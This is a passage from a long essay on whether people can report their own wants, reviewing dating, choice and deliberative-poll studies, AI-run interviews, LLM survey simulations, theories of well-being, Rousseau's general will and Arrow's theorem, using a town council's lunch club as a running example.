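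People whose partners matched their ideals were more interested in them, with a standardised effect of 0.37. Much of this effect came from traits that nearly everyone wants, such as loyalty. Once the researchers removed what people generally find desirable, the effect fell to 0.19. It fell to 0.11 when they also accounted for how well the partner matched the average person's ideals, which had an effect of 0.34. The average person's ideals therefore predicted someone's interest in a partner about three times as well as the distinctive part of their own ideals.

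Individual reports did even worse for single traits. On average, a partner who was one standard deviation higher on a trait attracted 0.27 standard deviations more interest. This rose to only about 0.31 for someone who had rated the trait one standard deviation more desirable than average. Religion was the clearest exception, with an increase of 0.13 instead of 0.04, probably because people really disagree about whether they want a religious partner.

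This doesn't necessarily mean that people know little about themselves. If everybody cared about kindness equally, even perfectly accurate reports couldn't predict differences between people. Participants also rated three other acquaintances, which let the researchers estimate how much people differ in the weight they give each trait. These differences accounted for only about 3% of the variation in romantic interest, so there was little for the reports to predict. Even so, an effect of 0.04 corresponds to about 0.2% of the variation, so the reports seem to have captured only a small part of the differences.

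The averages were much better. In the published rankings, how desirable people said the traits were has a correlation of about 0.85 with how strongly the traits predicted romantic interest. Some of that agreement is easy to achieve, because the list includes "disorganized, careless" as well as "loyal". People also made some errors in the same direction, which averaging can't remove. "A good listener" ranked 5th in stated desirability but 14th in predicting interest, while "smells good" ranked 15th and 4th. Heterosexual women ranked "attractive" 18th, but it came 8th in predicting their interest. For men the ranks were 9th and 7th.

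The researchers compared people's stated ideals with their reports of how they felt about somebody, not with their choices, and relied on their own descriptions of that person. "A good lover" ranked 12th among stated ideals but 1st as a predictor of those feelings. Perhaps people underestimate how much they care about this trait, or people in love rate their partners generously.

Timing also made a puzzling difference. In a separate American sample, Eastwick and colleagues recorded people's ideals and asked about a partner roughly three and a half months later. The earlier ideals predicted the feelings of 189 people who had since found a partner, with an effect of 0.24. For 687 people who were still single, the effect on their feelings about the person they most desired was 0.01.

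### Choosing homes and films

The best evidence that people know how strongly they want things comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 723 Americans each make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option came with a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with estimates based on the participants' choices.

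As in Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the weights came from the trade-offs people made. Earlier studies of self-knowledge assumed that everyone weights each attribute by its importance and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone or counting how many attributes favour each option. Only 40% of participants fitted the earlier assumption, so those studies probably misjudged the accuracy of many people's self-knowledge.

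The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which makes an accurate report easy, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

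These figures surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 of them and asked them to predict the correlation. The average guess was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three of them gave.

Nisbett and Wilson could have explained accurate reports as good guesses based on general knowledge. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for correctly judging the participant's weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the participants had not been paid for accuracy. So the participants had some information that the observers lacked. It may have come from introspection, but the researchers accept that participants could also have used memories or beliefs about themselves.

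The conditions made self-knowledge easier in three ways. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Every attribute that could matter had a label, whereas nobody labelled the position of the stockings. And participants reported on choices they had just made, so some may have remembered a rule they invented on the spot, such as "always take the bigger home", which is different from knowing a want they have had for years.

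Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. How people had chosen, how well the models fitted their choices and how well people understood the questions all predicted accuracy, but together they explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, such as attention and reasoning ability, reliably predicted the rest, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate. A pollster therefore can't improve a survey by giving more weight to respondents who say they know themselves well.

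### What the tests take as the truth

Each of these studies needed something other than the report to check it against.

| Evidence | Standard of truth | What it tests people's knowledge of |
|---|---|---|
| Nisbett and Wilson's stockings | The pattern of choices across a group | Why they chose |
| Choice blindness | The same person's answer or choice minutes earlier | Why they chose, and perhaps whether they had a settled preference |
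| Eastwick and colleagues' partner ratings | Reported interest in a particular person | How strongly they want each trait |
| Morris and colleagues' homes and films | Weights estimated from 100 choices | How strongly they want each attribute, and how they decide |

Choices are a good standard for judging what people say they want only if people choose what they want. The widower says he likes to be alone and turns down every invitation, so by that standard his report would be accurate even if he wanted company. Morris and colleagues' result therefore shows that people can describe what guides their choices, but it does not settle whether they have other wants that appear in neither their choices nor their descriptions.

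Researchers can avoid this problem when they study language models, because they can give a model preferences of known strength, which they can't do with a person. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), they trained models to choose between things like flats according to randomly generated weights, so they had a good idea of what a truthful report should contain. After the models were trained further to describe themselves, their reports reached correlations similar to the 0.80 that the paper gives as the best result for humans.

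None of the studies measured *m*, the share of people with a want who deny having it. The 87% of swapped faces that people failed to notice is not an estimate of *m*, and neither is the gap between 0.80 and a perfect correlation.

### A study that could settle it

To measure *m*, a researcher has to find out what happens when people get something they said they didn't want. Suppose the council secretly expects that some residents who turn down a lunch club would like one. The residents consent to a general study of daily life, and the council spends a month recording signs that they want company, as in the experiment with talks about food and cost. It then asks 1,000 residents whether they want a lunch club, how much they want it compared with other things, and why. Of these, 400 say yes and 600 say no.

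The council then picks half of each group at random and pays them to attend six lunches, and a neighbour walks there with anyone who is nervous. After that, the payments stop and lunch costs £3. The council counts someone as having wanted company all along if they showed the signs beforehand and keep coming afterwards. If people who had shown no signs kept coming just as often, the lunches would probably have created the want. Suppose 160 of the 200 who said yes meet this standard, and so do 60 of the 300 who said no.

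Then 220 of the 500 had the want, or 44%, and 60 of those 220 had denied it, so *m* is about 27%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. Of the 280 who didn't have the want, 40 had claimed it, so *f* is about 14%. A result like this would support the argument against questionnaires for wants of this kind. If only 5 of the 300 who said no had met the standard, *m* would be about 3%, and the council could reasonably take people at their word.

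The same study could test the other kinds of self-knowledge. The council could vary the price of lunch and compare how much each person will pay with how strongly they said they wanted it. It could also randomly assign people to busy or quiet tables each week. If a man says he comes for the soup but stays away whenever he would have to eat alone, he is wrong about why he comes.

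## Whether better ways of asking recover the missing wants

No council could observe its residents for a month and hold six trial lunches for every want they might have. Finding a better way to ask them would be easier. A form gives people little time to think, a fixed list of options and no chance to explain what they mean. If those are the reasons people leave out or misstate their wants, a better method could fix the problem. But if the widower would deny wanting company however skilfully anyone asked, asking cannot recover that want.

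### A weekend of deliberation

A deliberative poll measures what a sample of the public thinks before and after it has considered an issue properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a national one called America in One Room. It had five stages:

1. Survey researchers recruited a random sample of 526 registered American voters and asked them to rate 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
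2. The voters received briefing materials with the best arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members held different views had checked these for balance and accuracy.
3. In September 2019, the voters spent a long weekend in Dallas, discussing the proposals in groups of about 13. Moderators raised arguments on both sides and kept their own views to themselves.
4. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
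5. Before going home, the voters privately filled in the same questionnaire again. Nobody had to vote in front of the others or reach a consensus.

All but three people finished. A control group of 844 voters answered the questionnaire at about the same times, but had no briefing and no discussions.

Some opinions changed a great deal. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to take fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Support for a programme protecting people whose parents brought them into the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61% among Republicans and from 89% to 95% among Democrats. The control group hardly changed, so the news that month can't explain the shifts.

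Discussion seems to have been essential, since people in earlier deliberative polls who were given only the information changed their minds little or not at all. Simulations of informed opinion such as Althaus's adjust only for what people know, so they may miss the effect of discussion.

A weekend like this would probably help the man who forgot about the park toilets, because somebody in his group might mention them. It would help the woman who wants a bus to the hospital much less. She could talk about the bus for three days, but the second questionnaire is the same as the first and has no place for it.

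### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the participants again the following July. They used answers on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties to compute a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
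| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

About 70% of the shift on immigration and nearly all of the shift on the economy had disappeared. Health care was the exception. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the weekend's overall effect on policy opinions seemed to have disappeared.

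If participants had discovered wants they had held for years, they should have remembered more of those discoveries. A widower who realised in September that he was lonely would probably still know it in July. The results fit Zaller and Feldman's model better. People built their answers from new considerations they met during the weekend, then drew on others once they were home. On this reading, while in Dallas they formed opinions about refugees from broader wants they already had, such as for fairness or safety.

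But the reversal doesn't show which want was real, because a want can be masked again. While in Dallas, someone might discover a sympathy for refugees, then stop noticing it among friends who would mock it. It is equally possible that friendly strangers from the other party temporarily suppressed a real want for fewer refugees during the weekend. Distinguishing these cases would have required a record of what participants felt and did about refugees before anyone invited them.

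A difference in voting intention did last. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. The participants had been slightly more liberal and better educated from the start, but the researchers still found a gap after allowing for such differences, mainly among people with middling policy scores. They attribute the gap to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. Their general political knowledge was no higher at the end of the weekend but had risen ten months later. This looks more like an interest that began in Dallas and grew than one they had always had without noticing.

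Fishkin and colleagues argue that it hardly matters for public consultation if policy opinions fade, because the purpose is to find out what people think while the issues are fresh and they have weighed both sides. That is reasonable, since a jury's verdict still stands after the jurors forget the evidence. But the result of a deliberative poll is then an idealised want, and a council can't assume that its residents already had it.

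### Answers in people's own words

A simpler remedy is to let people answer in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines 1,500 answers to an open question in PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers across 75 countries. The question asked people to tell an AI system, in two to five sentences, how to behave. One researcher recorded which values each answer mentioned, and a second person independently did the same for a tenth of the answers.

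Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument so that they could judge for themselves, and some wanted unpopular facts. A questionnaire with a box for "truthful" would have recorded them all as agreeing.

Many answers also contained conditions. One person wanted an AI system that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Chatbot developers have raters choose between replies, but a choice between a chatty reply and a formal one would not express this condition. Averaging such choices would also hide the disagreement among the 15% of respondents who mentioned human-like behaviour, of whom 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings.

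As with any open question, though, people wrote whatever was on their minds. These respondents typically spent 13 minutes on a survey of about 20 questions and wrote about 40 words in reply to this one. Only 30 of the 1,500 asked for privacy, but many others may have wanted it too, since, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, people may not mention a want that AI systems usually satisfy.

Someone also has to interpret the answers, and agreement between the two human coders was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. So an open question removes some of the errors respondents make when fitting their wants into fixed options, but it adds errors made by the people who interpret the answers.

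Even so, what people wrote may sometimes be a better guide to their wants than what they chose. In a sample of 50 conversations from the same project, the researchers found two in which the user picked the reply with the most factual mistakes. A person who wants the truth can easily pick such a reply if its mistakes are plausible.

### Interviews by language models

When someone writes "be truthful", an interviewer can ask what she means. Interviewing a whole town used to cost too much, but a language model can now be used to interview thousands of people at once. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas, introduced one such method, generative active task elicitation. A person answers free-form questions from the model, which infers her preferences from the answers and uses them to make decisions for her. The method uses questions instead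 of waiting for instructions partly because people's preferences are often fuzzy and their introspection is imperfect.

Two follow-up questions could correct the mistake of the resident who asked for more police. An interviewer would ask what she hoped the police would change, hear that she disliked walking home in the dark, and ask whether street lamps would be enough. Asking "Is there anything else you would like?" would give the woman who wants a bus a chance to say so.

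Anthropic built an interviewer on its Claude models and first tested it with 1,250 professionals. In December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to take part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and based its follow-up questions on their replies. Claude then assigned each person one main want. The largest group, 19%, wanted to do better work. Another 14% wanted personal growth or wellbeing, 14% wanted help managing their lives, and 11% wanted more time for family, friends and leisure.

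Anthropic found that many people started by talking about productivity and moved on to something else when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible. For example, someone who had asked for automated e-mail wanted more time with their family. This is useful to know because there may be better ways to give them that time. But people who want to see more of their families usually know it already, so the follow-up question prompted them to mention the want and probably did not reveal it to them. The question may also have produced part of the shift, because almost anyone will eventually mention family, health or money if they keep explaining what a thing is for.

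The results are also a poor guide to what the public wants. Everyone interviewed used Claude, and the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. Each person could have only one main want, so someone who wanted both better work and more time counted towards only one of those totals. People may also hold back from an interviewer whose maker they distrust. In a separate Anthropic survey of 52,000 Americans, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

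Follow-up questions therefore seem able to fix many of the problems with a fixed form, such as missing options, ambiguous words and wants that people mention only as means to something else. It is less clear that they can uncover a want that the person has not noticed. An interviewer might point out that the widower had mentioned his neighbour four times and ask whether he missed company. The widower might then recognise the want, start wanting company because of the suggestion, or agree out of politeness, and the transcript could be the same in all three cases.

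### Predicting the answers to unasked questions

Even a long interview leaves most questions unasked, but software can try to predict the answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and asked it 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. They compared its answers with the person's own. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

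| Source of the prediction | Answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The model, given only facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The model, given the interview | 69.4% |
| The model, given the interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| A model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
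| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% reported for an earlier version of these simulations was calculated this way, and was not the share of answers they got right. By that measure, the model given only basic facts about people scores 76% (60.4 / 79.5), although it barely beat giving everyone the most common answer. A more revealing scale sets the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer at 0% and people's own consistency at 100%. On that scale, the model with only basic facts scores 5%, and the model with both the interview and the survey answers scores 67%.

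Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested more directly whether models can predict anything specific to an individual. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. If residents' interest in a lunch club averages 60 out of 100 and the widower answers 20, his deviation is −40. A model that predicts 60 for everyone gets the average right but captures none of his deviation.

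Across four sets of data, language models explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in how people's answers deviated from the average. Predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than the models in all four. About 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable when the same people answered the same questions twice, so the models were missing more than noise. Most of this stable part was specific to one person and one question, such as someone liking jazz more than most people do but disliking coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Giving the models fuller descriptions of people still left most of it unexplained, and training them on human answers made them worse at predicting it. For personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a low average error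 doesn't show that a model is predicting the individual.

Park and colleagues' simulations did better than this. Those given both interviews and survey answers matched the real person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a generic simulated respondent. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. The General Social Survey covers subjects such as politics and religion, where one answer helps predict others, and the models that Ahn and colleagues tested also did much better on support for policies than on other questions. A council might therefore get a fair prediction of someone's view on a bypass, but it should be more doubtful of a prediction that one man, unlike his neighbours, wants company on Tuesdays.

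Predictions could still improve a questionnaire. A council could have a model answer thousands of questions for each resident, then ask real people the ones with the most surprising results. If the hospital bus did well, the council would add it to the form. Konya and colleagues would need predictions like these to fill in their will matrix.

### The trouble with scoring predictions against answers

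All these accuracy figures measure how well predictions match what people said, which means treating the answers as correct. In the earlier example of the town, 60% of people want a lunch club, 40% of those people deny it, and 10% of everyone else claim to want one. Suppose one model correctly predicts every person's answer, and another correctly detects whether each person wants the club.

Scored against residents' answers, the first model gets 100%. The second gets 72%, because it matches the answers of the 36 people in every 100 who have the want and report it, and of the 36 who correctly say they don't have it. The scoring counts it as wrong on the 24 who deny a want they have and the 4 who claim one they lack. A developer would choose the first model, and the council would get an estimate that only 40% of the town wanted a club.

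The 79.5% in Park and colleagues' study is no help here, since it shows only how consistent people's answers are.

Park and colleagues ran one test against behaviour, using five games in which people made choices about real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with only basic facts about people and 0.29 with their interviews and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21. So hours of self-description, which helped the model predict what else people would say, did not help it predict what they would do with money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and the values they express without showing how these affect their behaviour when something is at stake.

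### A test that does not rely on answers

To show that a model can find unnoticed wants, researchers would have to test its predictions against something other than people's answers, and the trial lunches could provide this. The model could read interviews with the 600 residents who said they didn't want a lunch club, and pick out 100 who it predicts would be glad of one. The council would then randomly choose 50 of these and 50 of the other 500, and pay them all to attend six lunches. Neither the residents nor the people running the lunches would know whom the model had picked, because a warmer welcome for those residents could make its predictions come true.

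If 30 of the 50 residents the model picked keep coming when they have to pay, compared with 5 of the 50 it didn't pick, the model has found something that the residents' answers didn't show. But it may only have found people who are quick to start wanting things. The council would need the earlier signs, such as going to the window when the gate opens, to show that these residents already wanted company.

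Later choices are a fair test only after people have tried the lunches, since the widower would simply refuse another invitation.

The council could also ask residents whether they were glad they had gone. It should wait several months to ask, since the opinions people formed in Dallas mostly faded within ten months. The council should also compare the residents the model picked with those it didn't, because people can grow fond of something just by getting used to it. If both groups were equally glad, the model would have detected nothing distinctive about the people it picked.

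Regret is better for checking the opposite mistake, which is recording a want that people don't have. If residents who asked for a club get one and then wish the council had spent the money on something else, some of them may never have wanted it. The council would have to discount complaints about bad soup or a leaking roof, because people can make those about a club they did want. But regret is a poor way to find missing wants, because a man who has never been to the lunches is unlikely to regret missing them.

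## Whether unnoticed wants count towards a collective will

Suppose the council has run its trial lunches, checked the results against the signs it recorded beforehand, and established that 60% of the town wants a lunch club although only 40% says so. It must still decide whether to count the 24% who have the want and deny it. That decision turns on how much authority a want has when the person who has it denies it, which better measurement can't settle. The answer depends partly on whether satisfying the want would do that person any good, and partly on who may act on it.

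### Getting what one didn't know one wanted

According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In its simplest form, the theory counts wants that are satisfied without her knowledge. Derek Parfit found this implausible. He imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger recovers. On the simple theory, the recovery improves Parfit's life, though he knows nothing about it.

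In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Paul Forrester (2023) deals with such cases by adding an awareness requirement. Getting what she wants benefits a person only while she is aware both that it has come about and that she wants it. Most of his arguments concern awareness that it has come about. For example, Ann and Beth have the same desires, including that the town refurbish its park. The town is doing so, but only Ann knows, and Forrester thinks Ann is better off. He adds that anyone who rejects the requirement should gladly accept a dollar to forget that all her desires are satisfied.

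Yu (2022) explains these cases differently, holding that people usually also want to know whether they have got what they want. Beth therefore has one want satisfied and another frustrated. Forrester replies by imagining two copies of Parfit in different universes. Each wants the number of atoms in his universe to be prime, with strength 10, and wants to know whether it is, with strength 1, but neither ever finds out. On Yu's view, the one whose universe has a prime number of atoms scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the other scores −10 − 1 = −11, so their well-being differs greatly even though their lives feel identical.

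An unnoticed want fails the other half of the requirement, that the person be aware of the want itself. Forrester includes this half mainly for completeness, because he thinks people nearly always know what they desire. The case of Ann and Beth doesn't support including it. Suppose both women can see the finished park, but Beth has never realised that she wanted somewhere green to sit. She eats her sandwiches there every day and goes back to work in a better mood. It is hard to believe that she has to realise she wanted this before she can benefit from having it.

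Forrester might be able to count Beth after all. A referee asked how a dog could be aware of its desires without a concept of desire, and Forrester answered that awareness doesn't require concepts. If a dog can be aware that it wants food, then Beth is arguably aware of her want when her spirits lift at the park gate. The widower is arguably aware of his when he enjoys the lunches, even if he would still deny wanting company. Read this loosely, the requirement excludes few unnoticed wants whose satisfaction people can feel, but a strict reading implies that Beth doesn't get a benefit she plainly seems to get.

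Chris Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, sorts wants by their character instead of by whether people know about them. Much like Fanciullo, he distinguishes wanting something in a behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. On his view, a person benefits only from getting what attracts him. Heathwood borrows the example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees, though he has no interest in hearing it. Turning on radios does this man no good. In another example, a man craves the last slice of pizza but tells his friend he is full, because he thinks it right to be selfless. He does what he most wants in the behavioural sense but acts against his own interest, since only eating the slice appealed to him.

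On this theory, a lunch club could benefit the widower despite his refusals. Company appeals to him, as his face shows when a neighbour calls, and he is disposed to stay at home out of dread. But a want that shows only in what someone does may matter no more to his welfare than the want to turn on radios. A council that cared about its residents' welfare would therefore have to look at how they seem to feel as well as what they do.

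Heathwood considers the objection that his theory excludes too much. A perfectly calm being that excels at chess, and wants things only in the behavioural sense, would still seem to do better by winning. Heathwood suspects that people who agree are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings and even cries. A being with no feelings about the result would get nothing out of winning, just as the computer Deep Blue got nothing out of it. This seems right about Deep Blue but less clear about people. A depressed father may work to keep his children's home without feeling drawn to anything, and it still seems good for him that he succeeds. Heathwood could say that the benefit comes later, when the father's feelings return and he is glad of the house, but this implies that keeping the house does him no good until then.

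Even a correct theory of well-being wouldn't tell the council whom to count, because people vote for things that do them no good. A resident who will never ride the hospital bus, and resents paying for it, may vote for it because she thinks it fair. On Heathwood's theory she gains nothing from the bus, but nobody would refuse to count her vote.

### The will of all and the general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that citizens should always vote in the spirit of that resident. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguished the will of all, the sum of people's private interests, from the general will, which concerns only their common interest. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) illustrates the difference with a community that needs a turnpike. Each citizen would like to use the road for free but would also accept paying a fair share of the cost.

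Suppose 100 citizens have a cost to share. If they vote selfishly, a proposal that 60 of them pay nothing can pass by 60 votes to 40, and this is the will of all. A proposal that only Jones pays nothing would fail by 99 votes to 1, as would a similar proposal for any other citizen. In this sense the private wishes cancel out, leaving an equal share of the cost, which everyone can accept.

The same article argues that Rousseau used "general will" for three different things. In his *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), it is every association's implicit will to promote the good of its members. Leaders can follow this will without calling an assembly, or even knowing what it is, as long as they act justly. *The Social Contract* and its unpublished draft add a will that an assembly declares by voting, and a personal will towards the common good that each citizen finds in himself. In the published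 book, laws are legitimate only when citizens draw them from their personal general wills and declare them together.

The implicit will of 1755 is the closest of the three to an unnoticed collective want, since a people could have it without anyone recognising it. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* traces how he then removed, passage by passage, the ways in which a wise ruler might learn the general will without the citizens' deliberation. In the finished book, he says that a people can transfer power but not will. The personal general will is more like a masked want, because a citizen who sells his vote still has it but evades it. But Rousseau says that this citizen "sees perfectly well" that his good is bound up with everyone else's, so he isn't in the widower's position.

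Rousseau also wrote that when a citizen refuses to obey the general will, the others may force him to be free. How alarming this is depends on what determines the general will. *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will* (Hatch, 2024) finds that some interpreters define it as the result of a proper vote and others as whatever serves the common good. Hatch argues that it needs both, because a will is a capacity to decide based on some idea of what is good. Citizens share this capacity in the way that US Supreme Court justices share the power to decide cases, which none of them can exercise alone. If Hatch is right, an official can't discover the general will by studying citizens one at a time, however well he understands them.

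### The real will and its critics

Hatch also mentions Noone's (1980) interpretation, on which the vote gives people's actual will and the common good is their real will, meaning what they would have decided with full information and no mistakes in reasoning. The British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet had made that pair of terms famous in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899). Bosanquet argued that to find out what someone really wills, we must correct what he wants now by what he wants at other times, and then harmonise the result with what other people want. A man's wish for a fourth drink would give way to his wish to be fit for work, which would then have to be harmonised with his family's wishes. Bosanquet accepted that after much correction the man might not recognise the resulting will as his own. He thought that the laws and institutions of the state came closer to this real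 will than the man's passing wishes did.

L. T. Hobhouse attacked this reasoning in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (1918). He rejected the three claims he took it to rest on: that freedom lies in following one's real will, that this real will is the general will, and that the state embodies the general will. He argued that a man does not yet have a will he would have only after thorough correction, and that he might have to become a different man to acquire it. He also argued that institutions grow out of conflict and compromise, so they may not embody anybody's considered will.

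Hobhouse's point about correction counts against idealised wants, including those that Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate, but much less against unnoticed ones. The widower doesn't need to become better informed or more consistent before he wants company. He already shows that he wants it by going to the window when he hears the gate.

Isaiah Berlin's objection applies to both. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", he accepted that coercing people for their own good can sometimes be right. But he rejected the further claim that they are not being coerced at all, because they have willed the thing without knowing it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. An official who drove the widower to lunch against his protests could say that he was only giving the widower what he wanted. The widower could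 not refute this, since a man with an unnoticed want would protest too.

The best reply is that attributing a want to someone doesn't give anybody permission to act on it against what he says. A friend can be sure that the widower is lonely and still accept his refusal. She can also invite him again next month, tell him what she has noticed, or put a chair where he will pass it. She then treats his want as a reason to give him chances, but leaves the decision to him. Berlin's own distinction supports this reply, because it separates what someone wants from whether others may force it on him.

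Not knowing about a want doesn't by itself remove its authority, either. Parents put a fretful toddler to bed because she wants to sleep, even though she doesn't know it, and carers act on the unspoken wants of people with severe dementia. The widower is different because he is a competent adult who has refused.

The reply works less well for collective decisions, which nearly always go against what some people say they want. A lunch club costs money, and 60% of people in this town have said they don't want one. If the council counts the 24% as supporters, it spends their taxes on something they told it not to buy. It would be safer for the council to use the finding as grounds for a cheap trial, explain why, then ask again and abide by the answer. Unnoticed wants would then influence what people got to try and what the council asked them, but would count only once people acknowledged them.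 This fits the view that a vote has authority because somebody cast it. The drawback is that some people will never acknowledge what they want, and the widower may be one of them.

### Consent to a better process

People might agree in advance to let something other than their present opinions decide policy. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed roughly 1,000 online workers in the United States, who were not a nationally representative sample. Respondents disagreed sharply about moral questions such as abortion, but they generally favoured settling policy through a process of reflection, such as a democratic decision, lengthy thought about the issue or an argument among well-meaning experts who disagree. Support was higher when respondents imagined a future society of wise and well-meaning people. Support fell when they supposed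 that the process had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, but on average they still favoured almost every process.

Hobbhahn and colleagues then ran a second survey designed to overturn the result. Support weakened on some questions, for instance when the decision-makers had moral or political beliefs opposed to the respondent's. *Aligned with who* describes a third survey, in which the same team asked 1,000 Americans in March 2023 what values to put into AI systems smarter than humans. The team again concluded that people may be open to systems aligned with a process of reflection.

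These are also stated answers, about a situation that none of the respondents has faced. On average, respondents expected each process to bring out something closer to their own view, which makes the process easier to approve of. They were also judging whether the resulting policy would be good, and someone can think a policy is good without authorising anybody to impose it on her. It would be odd for a council to set aside what people say about lunch clubs because of what they say about reflection.

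### When complete knowledge gives no single answer

Even if nobody's wants were hidden and everybody agreed that all of them should count, the council could still be unable to say what the town wants.

Three residents rank three projects. Nora ranks the hospital bus first, then the lunch club, then the bypass. Ben ranks the bypass first, then the bus, then the club. The widower's answers match Ben's, so the bypass appears to be the clear winner, beating each of the other projects by two votes to one. The council then discovers that the widower really wants the club most, then the bypass, then the bus.

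| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Bus | Club | Bypass |
| Ben | Bypass | Bus | Club |
| Widower, as he answers | Bypass | Bus | Club |
| Widower, as he really wants | Club | Bypass | Bus |

With his real ranking included, Nora and Ben prefer the bus to the club, Nora and the widower prefer the club to the bypass, and Ben and the widower prefer the bypass to the bus. Whichever option the council picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. This is a majority cycle, and it appeared only because the council learned more about what people wanted.

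A council might hold the votes in stages, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining project. The bypass wins if the first vote is between the bus and the club, the bus wins if it is between the club and the bypass, and the club wins if it is between the bypass and the bus. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses the project, much as the order of Ruth's visits determined whether she wanted the island or the flat.

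The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and set four conditions. The rule should work whatever rankings people have. It should always produce a complete ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, so should the group. And the group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranks one option above another whenever one particular person does, whatever everyone else prefers.

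Most voting rules escape by letting people's views of a third option affect how the group ranks the other two. There are many ways to do this, and they disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | A, B, C |
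| 4 | A, C, B |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each voter who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities among the three options form a cycle, and the ranked-pairs rule drops the narrowest one, A's over B, so B wins. Each option therefore wins under one of the rules, even though everyone's ranking is known and honest.

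Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, so a defender of collective wills can propose counting the strength of each want as well. If Nora's want for the bus has a strength of 9 and the other two people care very little, adding up the strengths breaks the cycle. But this requires a common scale. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when each person's wants are measured on a separate scale. To add the strengths, the council has to know how Nora's 9 compares with the widower's numbers, and nothing in either person's wants determines that.

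### Pooling comparisons from different people

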